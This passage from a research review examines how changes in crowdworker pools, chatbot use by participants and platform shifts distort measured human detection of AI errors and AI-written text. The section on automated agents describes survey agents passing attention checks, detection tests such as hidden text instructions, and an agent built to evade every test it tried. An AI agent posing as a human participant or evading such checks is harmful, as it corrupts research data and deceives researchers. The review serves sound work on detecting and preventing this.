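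Part of the problem was people outside the United States who took surveys meant for Americans, often through rented remote computers that hid their location. For *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (2020), Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues looked for them in 38 earlier surveys with 24,930 respondents. They found that this fraud had existed for some time but had recently increased, and that the people committing it gave especially poor data.

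Ahler, Roush and Sood (2021), in *The micro-task market for lemons*, ran one survey in August 2018 and two more in the summer of 2020. They found no sign of a bot epidemic, since everyone who took their test for automated programs passed it. But they considered 25% to 35% of the data dubious, depending on the survey and the definition. The August 2018 and July 2020 surveys are the best ones to compare because both required a 95% approval rate:

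| | August 2018 | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious internet address (foreign, duplicate or blacklisted) | about 20% | about 10% |
| Claimed two or more rare traits, such as gang membership or an artificial limb | about 6% | 21% |
| Either of these | about 25% | about 27% |

After Amazon tightened its controls in 2019, fewer participants came from suspicious addresses, but more gave joking or insincere answers. One kind of bad participant had partly replaced another, yet the total share of bad data barely changed, so a researcher who tracked only that share would have called the pool stable. The two groups may affect a detection rate differently. Someone who struggles with English may miss subtle errors but still notice glaring ones, whereas someone who is joking might flag anything.

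The true number of participants abroad was probably higher than the addresses suggest. In July 2020 Ahler and colleagues also asked respondents for the date, and 17% put the day before the month, which few Americans do. Some of them may have been immigrants who kept the habit. If we count all of them, and those who wrote no date, the share of dubious respondents rises from 27% to about 35%.

The share of responses counted as bad also depends heavily on the definition of bad data. Marshall and colleagues discarded 5.2% of their responses in April 2018, and Ahler and colleagues flagged about 25% of theirs four months later, on the same platform and with the same approval rule. Quality may have fallen over that summer, but Marshall and colleagues judged the answers, while most of the flags in the later study came from internet addresses. A person with a suspicious address can still give sensible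 answers. Discard rates from different papers can't be joined into a trend unless the papers used the same rule to identify bad data.

### Why the same entry rule let in different people

Requiring a 95% approval rate screens out careless workers only if researchers reject bad work, and they rarely do. Hauser and colleagues report that researchers rejected 0.5% of submissions across 40 million tasks posted through the recruitment company CloudResearch, and that 49% of researchers had never rejected any. Ethics boards often require payment regardless of quality, and checking each response takes time. As a result, careless workers can have nearly perfect approval rates.

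By 2024, requiring an approval rate of at least 95% had become useless, at least in the experiments with over 1,300 workers reported in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (Shimoni and Axelrod, 2025). The experiments compared workers who met this requirement with workers admitted without restrictions and with "Masters", whom Amazon had selected for good performance. Each questionnaire contained five attention checks: two simple sums, two obvious statements, and a statement that a person diagnosed with cancer would probably feel glad. Workers passed the last check only if they chose the strongest possible disagreement.

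Fewer than 20% of the unrestricted workers passed all five checks, and the 95% group did no better. At least 90% of the Masters passed all five. Shimoni and Axelrod also asked every question twice in different words and correlated each person's two sets of answers. In the first experiment, the average correlation was above 0.7 for Masters and 0.11 for unrestricted workers. Dropping the unrestricted workers who failed the sums or the obvious statements raised that group's average only to 0.16.

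Mechanical Turk still had good participants two years after Marshall and colleagues discarded most of their sample, but the usual filter didn't pick them out. In the first experiment, the Masters were also older than the unrestricted workers (45 on average, compared with 33) and had much more practice at online tasks. A research team that switched to Masters to keep the quality of its sample constant would also have changed the sample's age and experience.

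CloudResearch offered another solution. It tested about 165,000 Mechanical Turk workers, approved roughly 100,000 and blocked the rest. Hauser and colleagues gave the same survey to about 300 people from each list and 300 who met the ordinary entry rule. When asked how much they would pay for a soda, 3% of the approved workers, 19% of the ordinary sample and 36% of the blocked workers gave answers above $20. Some of the researchers work for CloudResearch, which has an interest in the result, but these gaps are too large to dismiss for that reason.

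Such a list can also create a false trend. In *Assessing the Efficacy of a Participant-Vetting Procedure to Improve Data-Quality*, Rivera, Wilkowski and colleagues gave identical questionnaires to three Mechanical Turk samples, one from before CloudResearch introduced its vetting and two from after. The answers were more reliable after vetting began. In a series of detection studies, the same improvement in recruitment could be mistaken for an improvement in people's detection skill.

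### Participants who have seen it all before

Careful participants can also cause drift, because many of them have taken part in hundreds of studies. In *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015) invited people who had completed 12 psychology tasks to repeat them a few days, a week or a month later. Each task compared two versions of a question or situation. The average difference between the versions fell from 0.82 standard deviations the first time to 0.63 the second, and it fell most for people who saw the other version the second time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*, prior participation may matter even when people don't remember it, but the researchers found no direct evidence of the mechanism.

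Comparisons within one study are usually safer than comparisons between studies, but this result shows that they can also drift. Suppose 20% of the participants in an early study have done the task before, and 80% in a later one. If the effect is 0.82 for newcomers and 0.63 for the others, the average falls from about 0.78 to 0.67 even though the effect hasn't changed within either group. In a detection study, the measured difference between two models, or between people with and without AI assistance, could shrink in the same way. The example probably overstates the drop for most studies, since Chandler and colleagues repeated the same tasks within about a month.

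General experience can also build up across a whole platform. In experiments on Mechanical Turk, David Rand and colleagues found that people who had to decide quickly were more generous in cooperation games. They reported in 2014 that this effect weakened over time as workers became familiar with such games. A researcher who ran the experiment only at the start and end of that period might have mistaken the workers' growing familiarity for a change in people's intuitions.

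Newcomers to Mechanical Turk gave worse data, so recruiting only them would not have solved the problem. In the July 2020 survey by Ahler and colleagues, about 10% of the responses from workers with more than 1,000 completed tasks were dubious, compared with about 35% in the full sample. These veterans also finished 38% faster than workers with 500 to 1,000 tasks. They may have been more efficient, but practised survey-takers may also be quicker to guess what a study is about. In flaw detection, a veteran might expect a certain share of the items to contain planted errors and keep flagging items until they reach roughly that share.

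### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on July 30, 2026. In late August it announced that it would close the platform, and Amazon's *FAQs* (2026) confirm that it closed permanently on September 30. Until then, a team with an existing account could post an old study again under the old rules. The pool of workers would have changed, but the team could measure that change, as Marshall and colleagues did. Now nobody can repeat a Mechanical Turk study with the platform's workers or use the platform to invite the study's former participants back. CloudResearch's list of approved Mechanical Turk workers is no longer useful for the same reason.

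TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reports that Amazon named no replacement. Many detection researchers had already moved to other platforms, such as Prolific and Upwork. But Mechanical Turk still had plenty of users. Shimoni and Axelrod found 110 psychology papers from 2024 alone that relied on it.

Krista Pawloski, an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, said that many workers had left Mechanical Turk for competing platforms even before the closure, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). The article names Prolific, Scale AI and Mercor among the companies that now recruit people to train AI models. No published figures show how many former Mechanical Turk workers joined Prolific, but if large numbers did so in the autumn of 2026, its pool changed too, and detection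 rates could jump at that point even in a series of studies run only on Prolific.

#### What a change of platform does to a series

Platforms can differ a great deal at the same time. For *Comparing Health Survey Data Cost and Quality*, researchers ran a health survey on both Mechanical Turk and KnowledgePanel, a panel run by the polling company Ipsos. The survey included some made-up illnesses, and 14.4% of the Mechanical Turk respondents claimed to have at least one, compared with 0.5% on KnowledgePanel. Ahler and colleagues found suspicious internet addresses for 10% to 12% of their Mechanical Turk respondents in 2020 but only about 2% of respondents on Lucid, another cheap survey platform. Switching between such platforms could easily change a detection rate more than a new model does.

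Kitagawa's formula can't remove this jump because it requires each group's detection rate at both dates. A series that moves from Mechanical Turk to Prolific has only the Mechanical Turk rate at the first date and the Prolific rate at the second. Suppose workers on Mechanical Turk caught 60% of the flaws in a model's answers in 2022, and workers on Prolific catch 55% of the flaws in a newer model's answers in 2026. The series falls by 5 points, but the rate on Prolific has fallen by 13 points if its workers would have caught 68% in 2022, or risen by 5 if they would have caught 50%.

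A researcher can choose between these possibilities only if a study showed the same outputs to both pools at about the same time. The study must have been done close to the switch in the series, because Mechanical Turk changed so quickly that a gap measured in 2019 may be a poor guide to the gap in 2022. Researchers have been unable to run such a study since September 30, 2026, so any link between the old results and the new must come from existing data.

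## How many participants use language models during studies

Even when a series of studies stays on one platform, its results can drift if participants begin to consult language models. Since mid-2023, researchers' estimates of how many do have ranged from 1% to 84%, mostly because they counted different things, on different platforms and for different kinds of task.

### Estimates from 2023 to 2026

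The first estimate came from Mechanical Turk, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 workers $1 per summary to condense abstracts from a medical journal into about 100 words. They chose this task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. To recognise machine-written summaries, they trained a classifier on human summaries from an older study and on others they generated with ChatGPT. Of the 46 summaries they collected, the classifier marked 21 (46%) as synthetic at the usual threshold of 50% probability, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. With so few summaries, the two confidence intervals are wide, together running from 20% to 61%. The classifier labelled as human all five summaries that keystroke logs showed workers had typed without pasting anything, which gives some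 support for its accuracy.

A month later, a larger team repeated the task on Prolific. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave 168 workers no instructions about AI and estimated that 33% to 35% of the summaries were synthetic. Three weeks later, they ran an experiment with 720 more workers, some of whom also received no instructions about AI. The classifier's estimate for this group was 28%, but only 16% admitted to using ChatGPT, and 11% broke one of two strict rules, by finishing impossibly fast or by pasting in stray text from ChatGPT's web page. Estimates for the same group on the same day therefore depended heavily on the method. Across the whole experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers who broke a strict rule admitted to using a model.

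Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero relied on self-reports alone, asking around 800 Prolific participants whether they used language models to answer open-ended survey questions. About two thirds said they never had, a quarter said they sometimes did, and fewer than 10% said they did so very frequently, according to Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*. The most common reason was needing help to express a thought, and many also used AI when the instructions were unclear. Newer Prolific participants were more likely to report using it. If that pattern holds, a platform that recruits many newcomers could see more model use even if its existing members don't change their habits.

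In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin posted the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, for US participants with approval rates above 98% (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They flagged anyone who had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, anyone who had pasted text at least once per open-ended question, and anyone who admitted to using AI. These rules flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%).

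Xu and Malkin could not check whether the people they flagged had really used a model. Some Mechanical Turk workers who admitted using one may have been clicking at random, but this has little effect on the total, because the copy-paste rules alone would have flagged about 80%. A bigger problem is that pasted text may not come from a model. Marshall and colleagues found Mechanical Turk workers pasting in statistics from the internet in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and similar rules might have flagged them too. The gap between the platforms is so wide that it probably reflects a real difference in model use, but some of it may come from kinds of poor work that predate language models.

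The best evidence comes from records of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used the chatbot at least weekly, along with their Prolific records from December 2022 to February 2026. They looked for messages that workers sent to ChatGPT between starting and finishing a study. They used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any of the requested content, and checked a sample of the classifications by hand. They found such help in 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1.0%. The share did not rise detectably over that period.

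Yet 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT in at least one study. Both figures can be right because the average worker made more than 1,700 submissions, and just 5% of the workers (21 people) made 64% of the assisted ones, or over 200 each.

The 1% could be too low, since three quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose histories Sehgal and colleagues did not collect. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because they chose regular ChatGPT users. They separately surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers without selecting for AI use, and 11% of those asked directly said they had used AI in a study. Others received a list of statements and reported only how many were true, which hid each person's answer about AI. This method gave an estimate of 14%. Both figures look low, because about 63% of the survey sample used ChatGPT weekly, and if 68% of those people had used it in a study,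 as in the donated histories, the total would be at least 43%. The donors had done many more studies, which explains some of the difference, but people who have done hundreds of studies may also forget using a chatbot in one or two of them.

### Why the estimates do not form a trend

| Data from | Study | Participants and task | Evidence of model use | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Veselovsky and colleagues | 44 Mechanical Turk workers, summarising abstracts | Text classifier | 33–46% of summaries |
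| July 2023 | Veselovsky and colleagues | 168 Prolific workers, same task | Text classifier | 33–35% of summaries |
| 2024 or earlier | Zhang, Xu and Alvero | About 800 Prolific workers, open-ended questions in any past survey | Self-report | About a third of people, ever |
| July–August 2025 | Xu and Malkin | 50 Prolific and 49 Mechanical Turk workers, privacy survey | Copying, pasting and self-report | 8% and 83.7% of people, in this survey |
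| December 2022 – February 2026 | Sehgal and colleagues | 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT weekly, all kinds of studies | ChatGPT histories | 1.0% of submissions; 68% of people, ever |

The Prolific and Mechanical Turk rows can't be read as trends in model use from 2023 to 2025, because both the task and the method of detection changed. The task went from summarising a medical abstract, which is nearly ideal work for a chatbot, to giving opinions about drones. Over that period, measured use fell from a third to 8% on Prolific but roughly doubled on Mechanical Turk. The row for Zhang, Xu and Alvero doesn't fit into either sequence because it gives the share of people who have ever used a model. Unless new people join, that share can't fall, even if people use models less often.

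Only Sehgal and colleagues used the same method over a long period, and they found no increase in ChatGPT use during studies. Their result makes a large increase unlikely, at least among established Prolific members. However, they could not detect the use of Gemini, Claude or tools built into the browser, so total AI use may have grown.

Estimates can also be stated more definitely than the evidence supports. In a draft, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) wrote that up to 45% of submissions in their laboratory's studies were "evidently LLM-mediated". In the published version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), they say that 45% of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted something, which suggests only that they may have used a model. Reporting 45%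 as the rate of model use would therefore overstate what the pilot found. Xu and Malkin saw at least one copy or paste in 31% of their responses but considered only 23% suspicious.

### Automated agents

A participant who consults a chatbot still opens the study, reads at least part of it and decides what to submit, whereas an automated agent can read the pages, select answers and type text on its own once someone gives it a link. If agents filled a flaw-detection study, researchers would measure the model's detection rate instead of a human one. One person running many agents could also pass for dozens of participants.

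AI agents can pass the attention checks that researchers normally use to screen out careless participants. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials, so passing these checks is no longer good evidence that a participant is human. But this result doesn't show how many agents take part in real studies.

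In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood exaggerates the danger. They say that completing one survey from a link is much easier for an agent than keeping an account on a platform that verifies identities and compares each member's behaviour across studies. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody else can test his agent.

David Rothschild and Andrew Gordon, who both signed that reply, also worked on the largest search for agents so far. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Gordon and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They flagged 11% to 16% of the responses from Mechanical Turk as automated, and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged Mechanical Turk responses looked more like the output of older scripts than of language models. They were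 inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas the chatbots that the team ran through the survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

Prolific, which would benefit from a low figure, funded this audit and supplied the detection tool. Two of the authors work for the company and a third, Rothschild, used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that in a trial the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the project, objects that outside researchers can't verify such claims because Prolific has not given them access to the tool. His objection is fair, and Rothschild and Gordon make much the same one about his code.

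University researchers have since run a separate audit and described their tests openly. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first gave 12 tests to 211 people in person and to several commercial agents. They kept the five tests that agents often failed and people almost never did. One looked for unnatural typing, and another hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Among the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. The rate on Prolific was 6%, which is not statistically distinguishable from the in-person rate. It was between 9% and 20% on five other platforms, and 41% among workers recruited from Mechanical Turk through CloudResearch.

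These rates are higher than those of Gordon and colleagues, probably because the tests also flag some human participants. For example, a person who pastes in an answer from a chatbot can fail the typing test, so the 41% is not an estimate of how many Mechanical Turk workers were agents. But in both audits, the same platform did worst and Prolific had few agents, if any, which makes Prolific's involvement in the first audit less of a worry.

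Both audits could have missed agents designed to evade them. Zhang and colleagues commissioned an expert to build such an agent with full knowledge of their tests, and the final version evaded all four tests it attempted. But it took almost three times as long as a person and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so using it would lose money today. This financial deterrent will weaken if agents become cheaper.

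Researchers may also have suspected AI agents where there were none. A group led by Stefan Van der Stigchel suggested that patterns in response times pointed to bots in one of their own Prolific datasets. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the group accepts a critic's demonstration that these patterns are not enough to show that bots were present. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman of CloudResearch invited respondents to video interviews when their surveys looked automated, and found real people.

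Gordon and colleagues likewise conclude that the human participants are the larger problem. Platforms that recruit and keep their own members delivered better data than hybrids, which did better than marketplaces that pass on respondents from other suppliers. These differences were several times larger than the effect of agents or of people getting help from a model. Prolific, which paid for the study, keeps its own members and so benefits from this finding, but the finding is consistent with the large gaps between platforms that researchers measured before chatbots were common. For comparisons of detection rates, then, agents matter mostly in recent data from Mechanical Turk, and elsewhere a change of platform is the bigger concern.

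### Flaw detection

These researchers' figures come from writing tasks, opinion surveys or Prolific studies of all kinds combined. None of the researchers measured how often participants consult a model while looking for errors in AI output or reviewing code. The figures also don't cover the contractors, Upwork freelancers and university students who took part in the main flaw-detection studies of 2022 to 2024.

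Labelling is the closest common task, but the evidence on it is hardly better. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) presents a method for spotting workers who copy a model's labels. The researchers tested it on labels they generated with five language models, so their experiment does not show how many workers do this. Sehgal and colleagues classified some of the ChatGPT help as evaluation or annotation, but they report it together with attitudes and personal questions, in a broad category that appears in 55% of the assisted submissions.

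In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) questioned 100 people who had collected free-text answers, 58 of whom had used crowdworkers to evaluate model outputs. Forty-four of the 100 said they had noticed language model use in their data. They had not necessarily noticed it in evaluation studies, and a respondent would be counted even if only one worker had used a model.

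Participants probably use models more in flaw-detection studies than in the average study. Sehgal and colleagues found that participants got help more often in studies that took longer or paid better, and about half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge, comprehension or reasoning. Checking a long answer against a source takes time, and some teams, such as Wen and colleagues, pay more for correct judgements, which gives participants a motive to get a second opinion.

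On the other hand, clicking "correct" or "incorrect" takes much less effort than writing a paragraph, so participants may see less need for a chatbot. Xu and Malkin found that only 67% of the people they flagged answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, although every chatbot they tried got it right. This suggests that many of the flagged people used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest on their own. But this can't be a general rule, because 53% of the assisted submissions in the ChatGPT histories included help with a choice, rating or other fixed-format answer.

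The size of the distortion depends on where the true rate lies between 1% and 30%. In the earlier example, people alone caught 40% of flaws and a model caught 60% of those they missed. If 1% of participants consult the model, the measured detection rate rises by about 0.4 points, too little to affect any trend. At 8% it rises by about 3 points, and at 30%, the rate of model use for summaries in 2023, by about 11. A team therefore needs an estimate for its own task, since an average over all of Prolific could be wrong by a factor of 30.

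AI assistance also distorts comparisons within a study. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation from *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* in which a 10% rate of AI assistance shrank the difference between two experimental groups from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. If assistance became more common between two rounds of an experiment, this modest loss would be easy to mistake for a real narrowing of the gap.

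### What countermeasures achieve and cost

In July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues ran the best test of ways to prevent participants from using language models. They randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine combinations of requests not to use a model and obstacles to using one. The table shows their classifier's estimates of the share of summaries that were synthetic.

| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
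|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Request for the worker's own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking participants not to use language models, combined with an obstacle to using them, cut the estimated share of synthetic summaries by over 40%, but about one summary in six still appeared to be synthetic. Asking people to use their own words had almost no effect by itself. Showing the text as an image made it harder to use a chatbot in 2023, but chatbots can now read screenshots, so it would probably work less well today.

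The direct request also affected the summaries that the classifier took for human work. Those from workers who had received it contained 6.2% fewer of the keywords that carried essential information. Perhaps these workers tried less hard, or the "human" summaries in the other groups may have been better because some of their writers had help that the classifier missed. If a ban lowered the detection rate in a flaw-detection study, the new rate would be a better measure of human ability if people had lost outside help but a worse one if they had put in less effort, and the rate alone wouldn't show which had happened.

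Xu and Malkin's countermeasures gave similarly mixed results. When they asked 50 Prolific participants to promise not to use AI, their rules flagged nobody, compared with 4 of 50 without the request, but chance could easily produce that difference. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting for 51 other workers. Their estimate of model use fell from 84% to at least 27.5%, but they had to judge these responses differently because the block removed their main evidence. The data were still poor. About 29% of the workers gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy, and 14% sent no keystroke data at all, perhaps because they had switched off the script that enforced the block. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving copy and paste enabled and recording it.

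Such recording catches people who paste text from a chatbot but misses those who retype an answer. In flaw detection, participants may not need to paste anything, because they can show a chatbot a screenshot and click on the verdict it suggests. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* describes a tool that looks for over 15 behaviours, including pasting and switching tabs, and gives its false-positive rate as 0.6%. According to Sehgal and colleagues, however, this tool covers only open-ended questions. Counting tab switches is a poor substitute, since in Xu and Malkin's survey it missed many suspected users and flagged many other people. Participants in flaw detection may also leave the page for a legitimate reason, such as looking up a fact.

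Completion speed is also an unreliable sign of model use. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed model use treated unusually fast completion as an indicator. But the people whom Xu and Malkin flagged tended to be slower than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though this difference could be due to chance. A team that drops only the fastest participants may keep most of those who consult a model.

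Different checks also catch different people. After their pilot study, Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting and added several tests for bots. A hidden instruction to write the word "hazelnut" caught 16 participants, only 2 of whom had suspicious scores on reCAPTCHA, a widely used bot detector. Some participants who passed every check still submitted identical nonsense.

Participants who ignore a ban currently risk very little. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 assisted submissions to studies whose instructions, visible in the ChatGPT conversation, prohibited AI. Researchers had approved and paid for all 60. A few people account for most of the assistance, and removing the 21 heaviest users would have cut the rate from 1.0% to 0.4%. Sehgal and colleagues therefore suggest tracking workers across studies. A single study would rarely reveal who these people are, and only the platforms have the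 records needed to track them.

Each of these measures can create a break in a series. If a team had no rule about AI in 2023 and adds a ban and a paste block in 2026, its detection rate may fall because participants have less help, even if they are just as good at finding flaws. A ban can also affect participants' judgments by drawing attention to AI, which Rilla and colleagues warn may make them more suspicious. This is a particular risk in origin detection. The team can measure the break by randomly assigning half of its participants to the new rules and the rest to the old ones.

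## Whether experience with chatbots and expertise change detection

Even participants who get no help from a model during a study have changed since 2022, because many of them now use chatbots in the rest of their lives. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives the share of US adults who say they have used ChatGPT:

| Age | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |
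| 18–29 | 33% | 43% | 58% | 61% |
| 30–49 | 21% | 27% | 41% | 55% |
| 50–64 | 13% | 17% | 25% | 37% |
| 65 and over | 4% | 6% | 10% | 19% |

In 2026 Pew also began asking about other chatbots, which may explain part of the increase from 2025. That increase was only 3 points among adults under 30 but 12 points among those aged 50 to 64, so pools of different ages changed at different rates.

People in detection studies probably have much more experience with chatbots than the public. About 63% of the Prolific workers surveyed by Sehgal and colleagues used ChatGPT every week, whereas fewer than half of US adults had used it at all. Students may have even more experience. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that 95.6% of the trial's 68 participants had already used a language model. There seem to be no comparable figures for crowdworkers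 in 2023, so it is hard to say how fast that pool changed.

The share of chatbot users among US adults rose by 26 percentage points from 2023 to 2026. By Kitagawa's formula, if users' detection rate for flaws were 10 points higher than non-users', this shift would raise the overall rate by 2.6 points, a change too small for most studies to measure. If the gap were 40 points, the overall rate would rise by more than 10 points.

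The gap could also go the other way, depending on how experience affects people. Someone who sees many AI errors may gain *skill* at recognising them, which raises sensitivity, or only *suspicion*, which shifts the criterion. Someone who gets mostly good answers may develop *complacency* and stop checking, so they flag less of everything. If they also stop reading closely, their sensitivity falls too.

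### Frequent users who recognise AI writing

The most striking evidence of skill comes from origin detection. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers on Upwork to read English non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the other half from the same headlines. The readers said whether each article was AI-written and explained their answer in a paragraph. Nobody told them which answers were right.

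In the first round, five people judged 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Four of the five did little better than chance, on average catching 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagging about 52% of the human ones. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, caught 29 of the 30 AI articles and wrongly flagged one human article. Russell and her co-authors then recruited four more people with a similar background. Together, the editor and the four recruits caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of the human ones.

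The difference comes almost entirely from skill. Calculated from these averages, d′ is about 0.1 for the first four readers and over 3 for the other five. The first four treated any fancy word as a sign of AI and believed that people write more grammatically than models do. The other five knew which words models of the time overused, such as "testament" and "crucial".

But Russell and colleagues chose the extra readers in a way that makes the first-round gap look too large. They began with ten candidates who often used language models, had edited AI text and had worked as editors or writers. Each candidate judged five articles that had fooled most of the original readers, and had to get four right. The five who passed then judged the rest of the 60 articles, and the researchers kept the four who scored at least 90%. The 92.7% therefore comes from people chosen for doing well on these same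 articles.

Choosing the best readers suits the aim of finding the upper limit of human ability, but it doesn't give the detection rate for frequent users in general. All ten candidates had the right experience, but six failed to qualify. About two of the ten would have passed the first test by guessing, so the group probably had some skill, though less than the paper's title suggests.

The later rounds used new articles, so selection did not inflate those scores in the same way. They also made the task harder by using text from another company's model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), GPT-4o text that the researchers had paraphrased, and text from OpenAI's reasoning model, o1-pro. In the last round, the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the habits that the readers had used to recognise AI text.

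| AI articles from | Caught by majority vote | Average of the five readers | Third reader | Average of the other four | Average false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 92.7% | 86.7% | 94.2% | 3.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 94.0% | 100% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 94.7% | 93.3% | 95.0% | 4.0% |
| o1-pro | 96.7% | 79.3% | 16.7% | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| o1-pro, told to sound human | 100% | 74.0% | 0% | 92.5% | 7.3% |

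By majority vote, the five readers got one article wrong out of 300. Their average fell by 13 points between the first round and o1-pro, but the third reader accounts for the entire fall. That reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of both. If the researchers had recruited someone else instead, the series might have shown no decline.

The third reader's trouble also suggests that this skill can become outdated. The second reader, who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary and had never used Claude, flagged none of the human articles in the first round but 30% of them in the Claude round. Three other readers who had never used Claude did well. Even so, someone who learned to recognize the writing of 2024 chatbots may be looking for the wrong signs in 2026.

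### Why other studies find no benefit

The two groups in the first round differed by 36 points. If everyone who took up ChatGPT between 2023 and 2026 had gained that much, origin detection rates in a sample like the US public would have risen by about 9 points. Studies of ordinary users give little reason to expect such a gain. Jones and Bergen found no link between chatbot use and accuracy in their Turing tests, and Ramos lists an experiment in which 104 adults judged photorealistic images and the use of AI tools had no significant effect.

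For text, the most informative of these null results comes from Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. They showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages. In each pair, a person had written one passage and GPT-4o the other, and participants were asked which was the person's. Participants had rated how often they used AI on an eight-point scale from never to every day, and these ratings did not predict accuracy.

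This result doesn't rule out a moderate effect. At the extremes of the confidence intervals, daily users and people who never used AI could differ by about 1.2 in log-odds, equivalent to the difference between 50% and 77% accuracy. But the two groups in Russell and colleagues' first round differed by about 2.8, and ordinary frequent use almost certainly doesn't produce a gap that large.

The Czech passages in one experiment had about 100 words, while the articles in the other typically had 600 to 800, which gives a reader many more clues. However, the four unskilled readers saw the same full-length articles and did no better than chance. Longer texts may therefore help only readers who are already skilled.

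The kind of use probably matters more. One of the four poor readers used chatbots every day, but for work in finance and operations, not for writing. An editor who corrects ChatGPT's prose gets a form of feedback, because they spend hours with text they know is AI-written. Milička and colleagues tested the effect of feedback by telling a random half of their participants after each pair whether they had been right. These participants averaged 65.1% and improved as they went on. The others averaged 55.4%, did not improve, and were least accurate when they felt most certain. Someone who reads AI text without knowing it gets no feedback and may just become more confident in a bad rule.

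The range of skill within a sample is a further explanation, and it fits well with the first two. Suppose a tenth of frequent users edit AI text, and four in ten of these editors each catch 93% of AI articles, while everyone else catches 57%. Frequent users would then average about 58%. A study with a few hundred participants would find no effect of chatbot use, even though several of them caught 93% of AI articles.

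Some tasks are also too hard or too easy to reveal anyone's skill. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) recruited 165 people, largely through personal and professional contacts, so they were probably more familiar with AI than average. They were right only 54% of the time, but Pavão had picked the most convincing of several AI images for each prompt. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level recognised 98.6% to 100% of a chatbot's answers to medication questions. Nobody needed expertise to tell the chatbot's answers from the physicians', because the chatbot's had a median of 186 words and the physicians' only 77.

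#### Less suspicion among frequent users

Experience can change how readily people call an image AI-generated, even where accuracy stays the same. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, asked 32 US intelligence analysts to judge photographs and AI-generated images. Analysts who rarely used generative AI wrongly flagged 40.5% of the real photographs, compared with 18.5% for daily users, although overall accuracy was similar. The rare users must therefore have flagged more of the AI images too. Each group had only about ten people, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

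From detection rates alone, one would have concluded that using AI makes people worse at spotting it. The result also contrasts with that from the Reddit forum Elmas studied, where false alarms rose over the year. Both can be true if people who use image generators know what these tools can and can't do, while people who mostly hear about them grow more wary. A half-hour lesson had a similar effect to regular use. It raised the analysts' accuracy by 9 points, mainly because they flagged fewer real photographs.

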